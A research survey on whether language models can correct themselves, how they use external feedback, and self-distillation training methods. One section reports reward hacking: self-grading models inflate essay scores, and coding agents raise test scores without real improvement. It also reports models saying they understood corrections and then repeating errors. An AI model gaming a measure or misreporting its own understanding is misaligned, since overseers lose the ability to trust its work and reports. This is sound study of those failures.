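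Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 kept its maths answer about three-quarters of the time. It more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options on the common-sense questions often look plausible, and asking the model to review its answer seems to have pushed it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its accuracy on either test.

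Self-correction also uses extra computation, which a fair comparison must account for. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate an answer. Huang and colleagues found that this method scored 83.0% on the maths problems using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Some gains from self-revision came from incomplete initial prompts. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using a given list of concepts, and the developers reported that its score rose from 44% to 67%. But the request for feedback had described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first try, and Self-Refine then lowered the score to 75.1%. This finding covers one task and doesn't show whether Self-Refine helps with style and tone.

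### Knowing where to look

The best model that Tyen and colleagues tested found the first mistake in a solution only about half the time. They also tested what happened when a model didn't have to find the mistake. They took solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, kept the steps before the first mistake, and had the model generate the faulty step again until it produced something different. The model then finished the solution.

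Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. The procedure also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, although Tyen and colleagues tested only 45 right answers for most tasks.

Given only the location of its error, PaLM 2 could write a better step, which means that such a step was already among its fairly likely outputs. In simulations with less reliable error locations, the gains on wrong answers generally exceeded the losses on right ones once the locations were correct about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model that the researchers trained to find mistakes was better at finding them than the much larger PaLM 2 on four of five tasks, but it did not reach that accuracy.

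### A judge with the author's blind spots

Maths problems have an answer key, so scoring can reveal when a revision has failed. For essays, the model's own score may be the only one available. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with human ones in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

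The experiment started with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 graded an essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human graders with a background in the humanities then scored each version by that rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

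The model's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only item on which both kept rising. In the graders' scores, early gains in depth, detail and style leveled off or turned into losses. Grammar has fairly definite rules, so a model can check it more easily than it can judge an essay's substance.

A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded the essays without seeing the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore grade accurately, but became less accurate during the exchange. The inflation occurred when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw more than the other, the difference from the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that the two copies misread the rubric in the same way, which would be a systematic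 error.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human graders liked its later essays better. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. But newer systems can still optimize for the wrong measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports on coding agents that repeatedly revised programs to raise an easily computed test score. The score improved but performance on the real task didn't in 73.8% of the runs on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another. That score came from running the code, so even an outside measure doesn't prevent this problem if it tracks the real task poorly.

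### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal definition of what a model's judgement can add. Let f(y | x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average quality of its answers, for example the share that are right. The model also rates its answers, and a weight w(x, y) determines how much each one counts. In the simplest case, w is 1 for an answer the model accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Selecting answers this way produces a new distribution:

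f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(x, y)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to one. The generation-verification gap is the gain from the selection:

gap(f) = J(f_w) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then checks its work, accepting 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57.1% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17.1 percentage points over the original 40%. Fine-tuning the model on the accepted answers can make this gain permanent, except for whatever the training fails to copy.

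In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the model accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is positive only if a is larger than b, meaning that the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If 40 of a model's 100 answers are right and it accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong ones, it keeps 24 right answers and 36 wrong ones. The kept answers are still 40% right, so training on them teaches the model nothing about which answers are right. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training makes it worse.

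Whether the model can keep improving depends on what kind of mistakes it makes as a judge. If its mistakes are random and independent each time it judges an answer, the same 80% and 40% rates would raise accuracy to 57% in the first round, 73% in the second and 84% in the third. If it instead always accepts the same wrong answers, then after one round of training it produces only answers that it accepts. Checking them again removes nothing, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 57% however many more rounds are run.

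Real models behave more like the second case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on maths problems with Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. The models' answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at each question, the models found a correct answer less often than before training, perhaps because they had been rejecting answers that were unusual but correct.

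After the first round, two of the models scored higher than the answers they had selected for their own training. Song and colleagues found that the models had merely become better at writing answers in the format the test required. Any claim that a model has surpassed the feedback it was trained on has to rule out this kind of gain.

The size of the gap varies greatly by task. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models benefited from selection on four-by-four puzzles, since even easy checking takes some skill. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8%, and selection added 17.0 points, while the smaller versions gained nothing. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either, and no version gained as much as one point on trivia questions, although the largest got about 41% right.

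When Song and colleagues had a more capable model do the checking, the gap grew. The closed loop stalls because the model's own judgement has nothing more to contribute, so outside feedback can help if it rules out answers that the model would accept.

### Newer models looking again

Many newer models are reasoning models, trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often check and change their work along the way. Asking them to review the answer afterwards can therefore correct only the errors these checks missed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra self-correction gave such models only marginal gains, probably for this reason. These small gains don't mean the models are unable to correct themselves.

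Models still miss many flaws in their own answers on open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays from the California bar exam, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 which criteria it had missed, it reached 98.4% by the fifth turn.

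Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the feedback consisted of the same criteria that the grader used. A grader may want a point that a competent writer could reasonably leave out, and self-criticism would not reveal that the point was required. The result still agrees with Tyen and colleagues' earlier finding that models have more trouble identifying what to fix than fixing it.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from five models. Intrinsic self-correction is revision without outside information. The tests included logic puzzles in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These puzzles can be very hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires putting the values into the formula. A second look removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's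 accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are much harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed another 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, because it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good.

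Averaged over the five models, revision improved results on every test, so the consistent losses that Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 no longer hold for models in general. But Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with single first answers. They didn't test whether a vote among several independent attempts would have done as well. On the logic puzzles, revision rarely made correct answers wrong, which suggests real checking. Some of the gain on the other tests may come from the extra attempt.

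*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction correlated with lower accuracy among small models, including reasoning models. This doesn't show that longer self-correction causes errors, since harder problems may lead to longer attempts.

### Recognising a fact and producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models often recognise a correct fact that they can't produce, so self-improvement on facts may be less hopeless than it seemed after the trivia results. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could give it. They also retained recognition better than recall when training moved on to other subjects.

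The same difference appears in GPT 5.4. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score about half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Longer reasoning did not improve its overall accuracy at either task.

This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result. The false scores came from the researchers, whereas a model that selects among its own answers has to reject mistakes that it already produced as plausible answers. A person who suggests an answer may therefore help a model even on a question where the model can't improve its own answer. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether their models could improve by selecting among their own answers.

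They also tested what happens when a fact changes, by training the models on sentences that gave a new cure for the imaginary disease. The models soon gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old cure as correct too. None of the training sentences had stated that the old cure was wrong. A model can thus learn to produce a corrected answer and still accept the mistake when it checks its work. Self-distillation might do better because it can directly lower the probability of the old answer. But it trains the model on what to write, so a separate test would be needed to see how the model then judges the old answer.

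## When the feedback is right and the model still misuses it, 2023 to 2026

A model that judges its own answers poorly may still improve if someone who knows the right answer explains what went wrong. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model can improve with such help. When a model failed a problem, a second model with access to the reference solution wrote feedback on the attempt, and the first model tried again, for up to ten rounds.

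The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions with four options each. For each test, Jiang and colleagues estimated the score a model could reach by using all the sound feedback it received. The best models stayed 15 to 25% below that score on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. On hexadecimal (base-16) multiplication, no model got more than 20% right. The researchers call this failure to fully use clear, correct feedback "feedback friction".

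Even a gap this small on GPQA is surprising, because the exchange continued only while the answer was wrong. A model that crossed off each failed option would have reached the right one by its fourth attempt, without understanding the feedback. A model that was still wrong after ten rounds had repeated wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure. Failure to use good feedback accounted for between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the test and the version. The 100% figure is from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it rests on few cases. Most of the remaining failures involved feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's labels.

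The models made some use of the feedback. Two Llama 4 models and Llama 3.3 scored higher when the feedback explained the mistake than when it only said that the answer was wrong, and higher still when a stronger model wrote the explanation. When asked whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, and they answered that they would update their view more than 96% of the time, but they often repeated the error afterward. A model's statement that it has understood a correction is therefore poor evidence that it will apply the correction in its next answer.

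### Why correct advice goes unused

The best predictor of resistance that Jiang and colleagues found was how consistently a model gave the same answer. They sampled 50 answers to a question, with the previous attempt and the feedback in the prompt, and grouped them by final result. If P(C) is the estimated probability of result C, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Entropy is zero when every sample agrees and about 0.69 when two results are equally likely. Feedback corrected close to 0% of initially wrong answers where entropy was lowest and between 40% and 80% where it was higher. This share is calculated as (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy).

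The researchers measured entropy when the feedback was already in the prompt, so low entropy might only be a sign that the model was disregarding the feedback. Measuring confidence before the feedback arrived would better test whether confidence causes models to ignore feedback.

Several other explanations failed. Models were no more resistant to feedback on familiar subjects, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages, and the number of reasoning steps in a problem hardly mattered. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves are probably not the cause.

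The researchers also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. This produced more varied answers but few additional correct ones. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that matched an earlier failure worked better. Scores still stayed below the attainable level, and on multiple-choice questions the gain does not require the model to use feedback better, because software removed the failed answers.

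Confident errors of this kind are a problem for self-distillation because the student learns nothing from feedback that doesn't change the self-teacher's predictions.

### Newer models that hear they are wrong

The models in that study date from late 2024 and early 2025. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six newer ones, the latest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition, the feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right (or, on a medical test, its score). In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A run ended early when a judge model found at least three submissions in a row equivalent.

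On Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions, 46.2% of the runs with right-or-wrong feedback ended with the model repeating essentially the same answer after being told it was wrong. The same happened in 31.0% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, and in 30.3% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which the study used only twelve. This is weaker evidence of resistance than the 2025 result, because the feedback contained no hint of what to change and the models may have had no better answer to give.

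Even this minimal feedback helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success in both conditions if any submission was right, so the difference doesn't come from knowing which answer to keep. Successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions on average, which suggests that being told an answer was wrong kept the models trying. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three tests, the effect of feedback was not statistically significant.

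More informative feedback does not always help more. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking achieved the best puzzle score, 68%, with feedback that suggested what to do. With a different prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same model got steadily worse as the feedback became more informative. Two other models reached their best score, 18%, when they were just allowed to continue from their saved progress, so the paper attributes most of that gain to the new attempt rather than the feedback.

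In very small models, the whole gain from feedback can come from the extra attempt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback on failed programs, using models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. No kind of feedback did better than letting the model try again without feedback for the same number of outputs.

Models can also respond to feedback without following it. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), a young man on a men's netball team asked for a chest-training plan. The model refused, as the task required, but according to the feedback, the refusal had to be explicitly based on his gender. Each revision reworded the refusal and still cited the netball team. Even revisions that addressed all the feedback often failed, because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. On programming tasks, some models resubmitted the failed program unchanged.

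### A correction applied too widely

A model that does act on a correction has to apply it only where it is relevant. Stephan and colleagues wrote or generated 100 pieces of feedback that each held only in some situations, and tried several ways of teaching them to Mistral-7B, a small open model. One piece was to answer specific Python questions with code alone. It applies to "How can I implement backprop in Python?" but not to "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", which looks similar but calls for an ordinary answer.

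Their method, C3PO, starts by having GPT-4 work out the scope. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request to which the feedback could apply, then writes requests that fall within its scope and near misses that do not. An existing dataset supplies unrelated requests, such as a question about the Haitian revolution. Mistral answers all of them in its usual way, then revises only the in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises the sum

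L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near misses)

The direct preference optimization (DPO) term makes the revised answers more probable relative to the original ones. The two supervised fine-tuning (SFT) terms train the model to keep giving its old answers on other prompts, and the λ values set the weights of these two terms.

The researchers scored how much the model's behaviour had changed from the original model's. Where the feedback applies, 1 means the new answer follows it much better and 0 means no improvement. Where it doesn't apply, any change counts as overgeneralisation, so 0 is ideal.

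| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus old answers to other requests | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt in the first row told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but the model still changed its behaviour a lot elsewhere. Having it reason about relevance first halved these unwanted changes but also removed much of the improvement where the feedback did apply, so the model had largely become less likely to use the feedback at all, rather than better at judging when to use it. C3PO struck a better balance between limiting the unwanted changes and keeping the improvement. A stricter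 version trained the model to match all its old probabilities on out-of-scope requests, instead of just its old answers, and this weakened its use of the feedback where it was relevant.

This success depends on how well GPT-4 judged the scope of the feedback. GPT-4 wrote both the in-scope requests and the near misses, and the researchers held back some of these requests for the test. If GPT-4 had misjudged the scope, the model would have learned the error and scored well on the test for repeating it. GPT-4 also graded most of the answers. Stephan and colleagues acknowledge that the revised answers represent the desired change only as far as the model being trained interprets the feedback correctly.

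Their mathematics bears directly on whether a trained model can exceed that interpretation. Let π₋ be the original model's probability of an answer, and π₊ its probability when the model revises with the feedback in view. They showed that ideal training on such pairs leads to

π* ∝ (π₊ / π₋^(1−β))^(1/β)

Here β is a training setting, and smaller values let the model move further from its starting point. At β = 1 the trained model is exactly π₊, the model that can see the feedback. At lower values it shifts further from the starting point than π₊ does. Suppose there are only two answers, and the one that follows the feedback has a probability of 20% without the feedback and 60% with it. At β = 0.5 the two answers get weights of 0.6²/0.2 = 1.8 and 0.4²/0.8 = 0.2, so the trained model follows the feedback 90% of the time.

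The student would then be more consistent than the model that taught it. However, the formula works the same whether or not the preferred answer is right. If "be kinder" raises the probability of a flattering answer from 20% to 60%, the same training raises it to 90%. A student can exceed its teacher by going further in the direction of the teacher's interpretation, but this amplifies a misreading as much as a correct reading.

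Newer models still apply preferences too widely. In the 2026 tests by Jang, Jun and Lee, Gemma-4-31B-it could identify almost every inapplicable preference when asked, yet it let those preferences influence its answers. Its success at identifying them suggests that a capable model might now sort out which preferences apply, as GPT-4 did for Mistral.

### Taking a question for a correction

Models can also read a correction into a message that contains none. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions from seven tasks, including science, law and logical fallacies, and then challenged every answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

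The wording of the challenge mattered a lot. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" led to a changed answer in 23.5% of cases and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" led to a changed answer in 57.3% and lowered accuracy by 22.9 points. Saying that a teacher had called the answer wrong had nearly the same effect.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the models could partly distinguish between them. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its initial answers were right, so it had far more right answers to lose. These averages imply that it abandoned right answers on roughly 9% of the questions and corrected wrong ones on at most 3.5%.

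In the terms of the early theory, the models had a wrong feedback model. The experimenters challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge carried no information about whether an answer was right. In ordinary conversation people presumably object more often to wrong answers, so it is reasonable to give an objection some weight. But if users challenged wrong answers three times as often as right ones, an answer with an 88.4% chance of being right would, by Bayes' rule, still have a 72% chance after a challenge, so a model would need a better reason than the challenge itself to abandon it.

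Laban and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on artificial conversations of this kind, which cut its loss of accuracy by 60%. The ten original models are long out of date. In 2026 experiments by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, newer models rarely abandoned right answers on logic puzzles when asked to look again. This is only a partial update, because the requests did not express a user's disagreement, which did the most damage in 2023. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warmth training adds more errors when users voice a mistaken belief, which suggests that such pressure still matters.

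Models give way to an empty question in one result and resist a detailed correction in the other. The results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show one model doing both. They are compatible, though, because a model can be too easily swayed by signs of disapproval and still fail to follow the reasoning that would lead it to the right answer.

### Following one's own reasoning

Moral feedback is further complicated because a model may have written down its own reasons before the feedback arrives. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Some questions invited a stereotype by asking which of two people had done something when the text gave no way to tell, so the right answer was "unknown". Another test asked the models to continue a piece of text without toxic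 language. A larger model commented on each attempt but was told not to give the answer.

Mistral-7B did better on all twelve tests with outside feedback than with a simple instruction to avoid bias or toxicity. On stereotypes about age, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with the instruction and to 98.8% with outside feedback. Small models could therefore act on moral feedback, at least where the right answer was always the same.

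The researchers then tested prompts that contained both the feedback and the model's reasoning. They measured how much each part raised the probability of the desired answer, and the reasoning had more influence. They also compared the models' internal activity with the activity produced by statements supporting the right answer. By this measure, the feedback was usually more helpful than the reasoning, even though the models relied more on the reasoning.

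How much this preference hurt performance depended on the task. On the age questions, Mistral-7B scored 99.3% with reasoning alone, slightly more than with feedback, so relying on its own reasoning did no harm. On the toxicity test, where lower is better, the average score was 0.043 with the model's reasoning, 0.022 with outside feedback and 0.029 with both. Adding its own reasoning made the model use good feedback less well. These scores support a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot use outside feedback effectively. The feedback helped a great deal, and the reasoning only sometimes interfered.

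This could matter for self-distillation. If the student's attempt contains a mistaken line of reasoning, the self-teacher may continue it at each later step, even though it was given the feedback.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models two of their own continuations from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than their revisions had reduced toxicity. The comparison is not quite fair, because toxicity was low from the start and many pairs may have differed very little. But it suggests that a model may fix a fault without being able to tell that it has, a possibility that later experiments tested much more thoroughly.

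### Repairs that models cannot find or recognise

The best evidence that current models do make good use of feedback comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They took OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and planted four kinds of fault: reversed cause and effect, a missing detail, a wrong name, or a reversed logical condition. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the faulty answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B gained more than 30 points, from 42.7% to 77.9% according to the paper's text or from 49.2% to 80.8% according to a table. Both conditions allowed one revision, so an extra attempt can't explain the difference.

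The advantage shrank as the feedback became vaguer, but it did not disappear.

| Model revising the answer | No feedback | "This is wrong" | Problem described | Fix explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, merely hearing that the answer was wrong accounted for about a third of the full gain.

These results are more consistent with Jiang and colleagues' than they first appear. A planted fault is a small flaw in an otherwise good answer by a strong model, and the model revising it has no earlier reasoning of its own to stick to. In the friction experiments, the model had already failed to solve the problem and often had to find a new solution. Feedback seems to work well when it points to a local repair that the model can already make. Tyen and colleagues found the same in 2023 when they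 told models where their reasoning had gone wrong.

Feedback can help stronger models on whole problems too, if it is good enough. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) had GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini give each other feedback. On one test, GPT-5 mini peaked at 94.4% with GPT-5's comments, against 93.0% when it was told only whether its answers were correct. But in another comparison, GPT-5 got 82.8% with right-or-wrong feedback and only 74.5% with another model's comments. Comments helped only when the model giving them was good at the task, so some apparent failures to use feedback may be sensible or unavoidable responses to bad feedback.

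Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' feedback in real conversations raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are much less trustworthy than those for the planted faults. A model judged which complaints had been resolved, and its agreement with a human reviewer, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults. Kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was lower partly because users often don't say what would resolve their complaint, whereas the researchers knew exactly which faults they had planted.

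As described earlier, when the repair came from feedback alone, the judge that compared revisions picked Gemini 3 Flash's repaired answer little more than half the time, even on the planted faults. The same judge model could reliably confirm a repair to a planted fault when it was given the explanation of the fix, because the explanation told it what to look for.

A model has to question every statement in a long answer to find a fault unaided. Feedback removes most of that search. For example, if a model leaves a condition out of a database command, so that the command deletes every user's account, it can add the condition once someone mentions it. But when the model judges two finished revisions, it has to search again, because they differ in many places and nothing indicates which difference matters. It may then prefer a revision with a clearer layout to one that fixes the command.

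The researchers found more direct evidence that finding and recognising faults go together. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, in which only the revision made with feedback had repaired the fault. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the fault without help, compared with 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback. The models also had trouble judging their own revisions. Gemini chose its own repaired answer 54.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B did so 67.6% of the time, 13 points less often than Gemini did when judging Qwen3-8B's revisions.

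Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that users supply information missing from the model's weights. That is plausible for a preference or a fact about the user's situation, but less convincing for the planted faults. The judge nearly always preferred the original answer to its corrupted copy when nothing else had changed, so it had the knowledge to detect the fault but did not apply it where it was needed.

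Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. Gemini 3 Flash repaired about 1,726 of the 2,000 planted faults without feedback. If the labelling model had wrongly marked 3% of those repairs as failures, most of those roughly 52 cases would be among the 205 where only the revision with feedback was labelled a success. The judge would have been right not to favour the revision with feedback in those cases. This could account for part of the judge's poor record with Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, but probably not for the whole pattern, since Qwen3-8B's results come from 574 cases and its own judgement was still clearly worse than the stronger model's.

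Across all the planted faults, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions without feedback in 37.8% of cases and those with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. A developer who relied on this judge to check whether feedback works would conclude that feedback had made the model worse, even though the model repaired more faults with it. Earlier researchers who scored such revisions with a reward model reached a similar conclusion about users' feedback.

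Selecting training examples this way could discard improvements that only feedback made possible, because the judge is least reliable on faults the model can't repair by itself. Training directly on the predictions of a model that has seen the feedback avoids this loss, but it also removes the judge's check.

Showing the judge the feedback is an obvious remedy when the feedback identifies the fault, as it did with the database command. With "Be kinder", the judge would first have to decide what the request means. If the judge is a copy of the same model and takes the request as a call for more agreement, it would approve the flattering reply.

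## Training a model on its own feedback-informed predictions, January to March 2026

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model directly on the predictions it makes with the feedback in its prompt, so no judge has to decide whether a revision is an improvement. The "Don't include n" example comes from their paper, but most of their experiments used harder programming problems, where a computer can test the code by running it. The results therefore test fairly directly whether a student can outperform its self-teacher.

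### One update, step by step

SDPO starts by having the model answer each question in the ordinary way, eight times in most of the experiments. For programming questions, software ran each program and returned a message such as "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the crash. If one of the eight programs passed its tests, it could also serve as feedback on the failed ones.

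The model then receives a second prompt with the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly. The software puts the original attempt after this prompt, instead of having the model write a new answer, and computes the model's probability for each possible next token at every position. This is much faster than generating text because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

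Let x be the question, f the feedback, y the attempt, and y_<t the part of the attempt before position t. For a possible next token v, the method compares the self-teacher's probability with the student's:

A_t(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t)]

This log-ratio is positive if the feedback makes v more probable and negative if it makes v less probable. Suppose the attempt has reached `range(1, n`. The student assigns 80% to adding "+ 1" and 20% to closing the bracket. The self-teacher, with "Don't include n" in its prompt, assigns them 10% and 90%. The log-ratios are ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.08 for "+ 1" and ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ +1.50 for the bracket.

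SDPO measures the overall distance between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × log [p(i) / q(i)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 ≈ 1.36. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, adds up the divergences at all positions in the attempt:

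L = Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad π(· | x, f, y_<t))

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. "Stopgrad" holds the self-teacher's predictions fixed during the update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the distance by making the model ignore the feedback. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

### One reward for the whole attempt

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that learns only from scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and uses the result to weight every token in that attempt. Suppose two of eight programs pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The average is 0.25, so every token in a passing program gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25, even if the token had nothing to do with the failure.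 If all eight programs fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. SDPO can still learn from such a group, because each failed program comes with a message.

The main programming test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems. Qwen3-8B initially solved 27.9% of them. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

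SDPO differs from GRPO in using the content of the feedback and in giving each token its own weight. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's log-ratios over each attempt, so that every token in the attempt got the same weight, as in GRPO. This version did better than GRPO but worse than full SDPO. Using the content of the feedback therefore helped by itself, and weighting each token separately helped further.

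### Training on revised answers

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026), a critic comments on the model's first answer, and the model writes a second one with the comment in its prompt. Training then makes good second answers more probable when the model is given only the question. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights.

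The weight of each second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a right second answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO would instead subtract the average reward of the second answers. If good feedback makes second answers right 95% of the time, all eight in a group will be right about 66% of the time. Each answer in such a group would then get a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group even if its first answers were mostly wrong.

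On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, the model's first answers improved from 5.8% correct to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% after GRPO. On a set of competition maths problems, they went from 37.6% to 54.8%, slightly above GRPO's 52.6%. Written critiques worked better than telling the model only whether its first answer was right. But the critic was about 30 times as large as the model being trained, so part of the gain may come from the critic's knowledge of how to solve the problems.

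This method also uses rewards to check its revisions. If the model misunderstands a critique and writes a wrong second answer, the low reward makes that answer less probable. SDPO has no such check on the self-teacher's predictions, but it can learn from messages on tasks where nobody can supply a reward.

### Passing the first teacher

Hübotter and colleagues tested how good the self-teacher was at the start by having Qwen3-8B, before any SDPO training, answer the programming questions with feedback in its prompt. They then trained the model with SDPO for 60 steps and tested it without feedback. They repeated this for several kinds of feedback.

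| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct programs, if it had any | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The student clearly outperformed the initial self-teacher whenever the feedback included test results. When the feedback contained only the model's own correct programs, the student did no better than the teacher. The model has such a program only for questions it can already solve some of the time, while test results give it new outside information after every failure, even on questions it has never solved. These runs cover one model and one set of questions, but they suggest that outside information caused much of the gain.

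Including the failed attempt in the prompt made the self-teacher worse. Its new program produced the same output as the old one in 30.0% of cases, compared with 10.1% without the attempt.

Qwen3-8B was scored on the same 131 questions before and after training, so easier questions don't explain the change in its score. However, it also trained on these questions, and a random half of the tests used for the final score had supplied the feedback during training. The paper also compares SDPO's 48.8% with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%, which is unfair because Qwen3-8B had trained on the questions.

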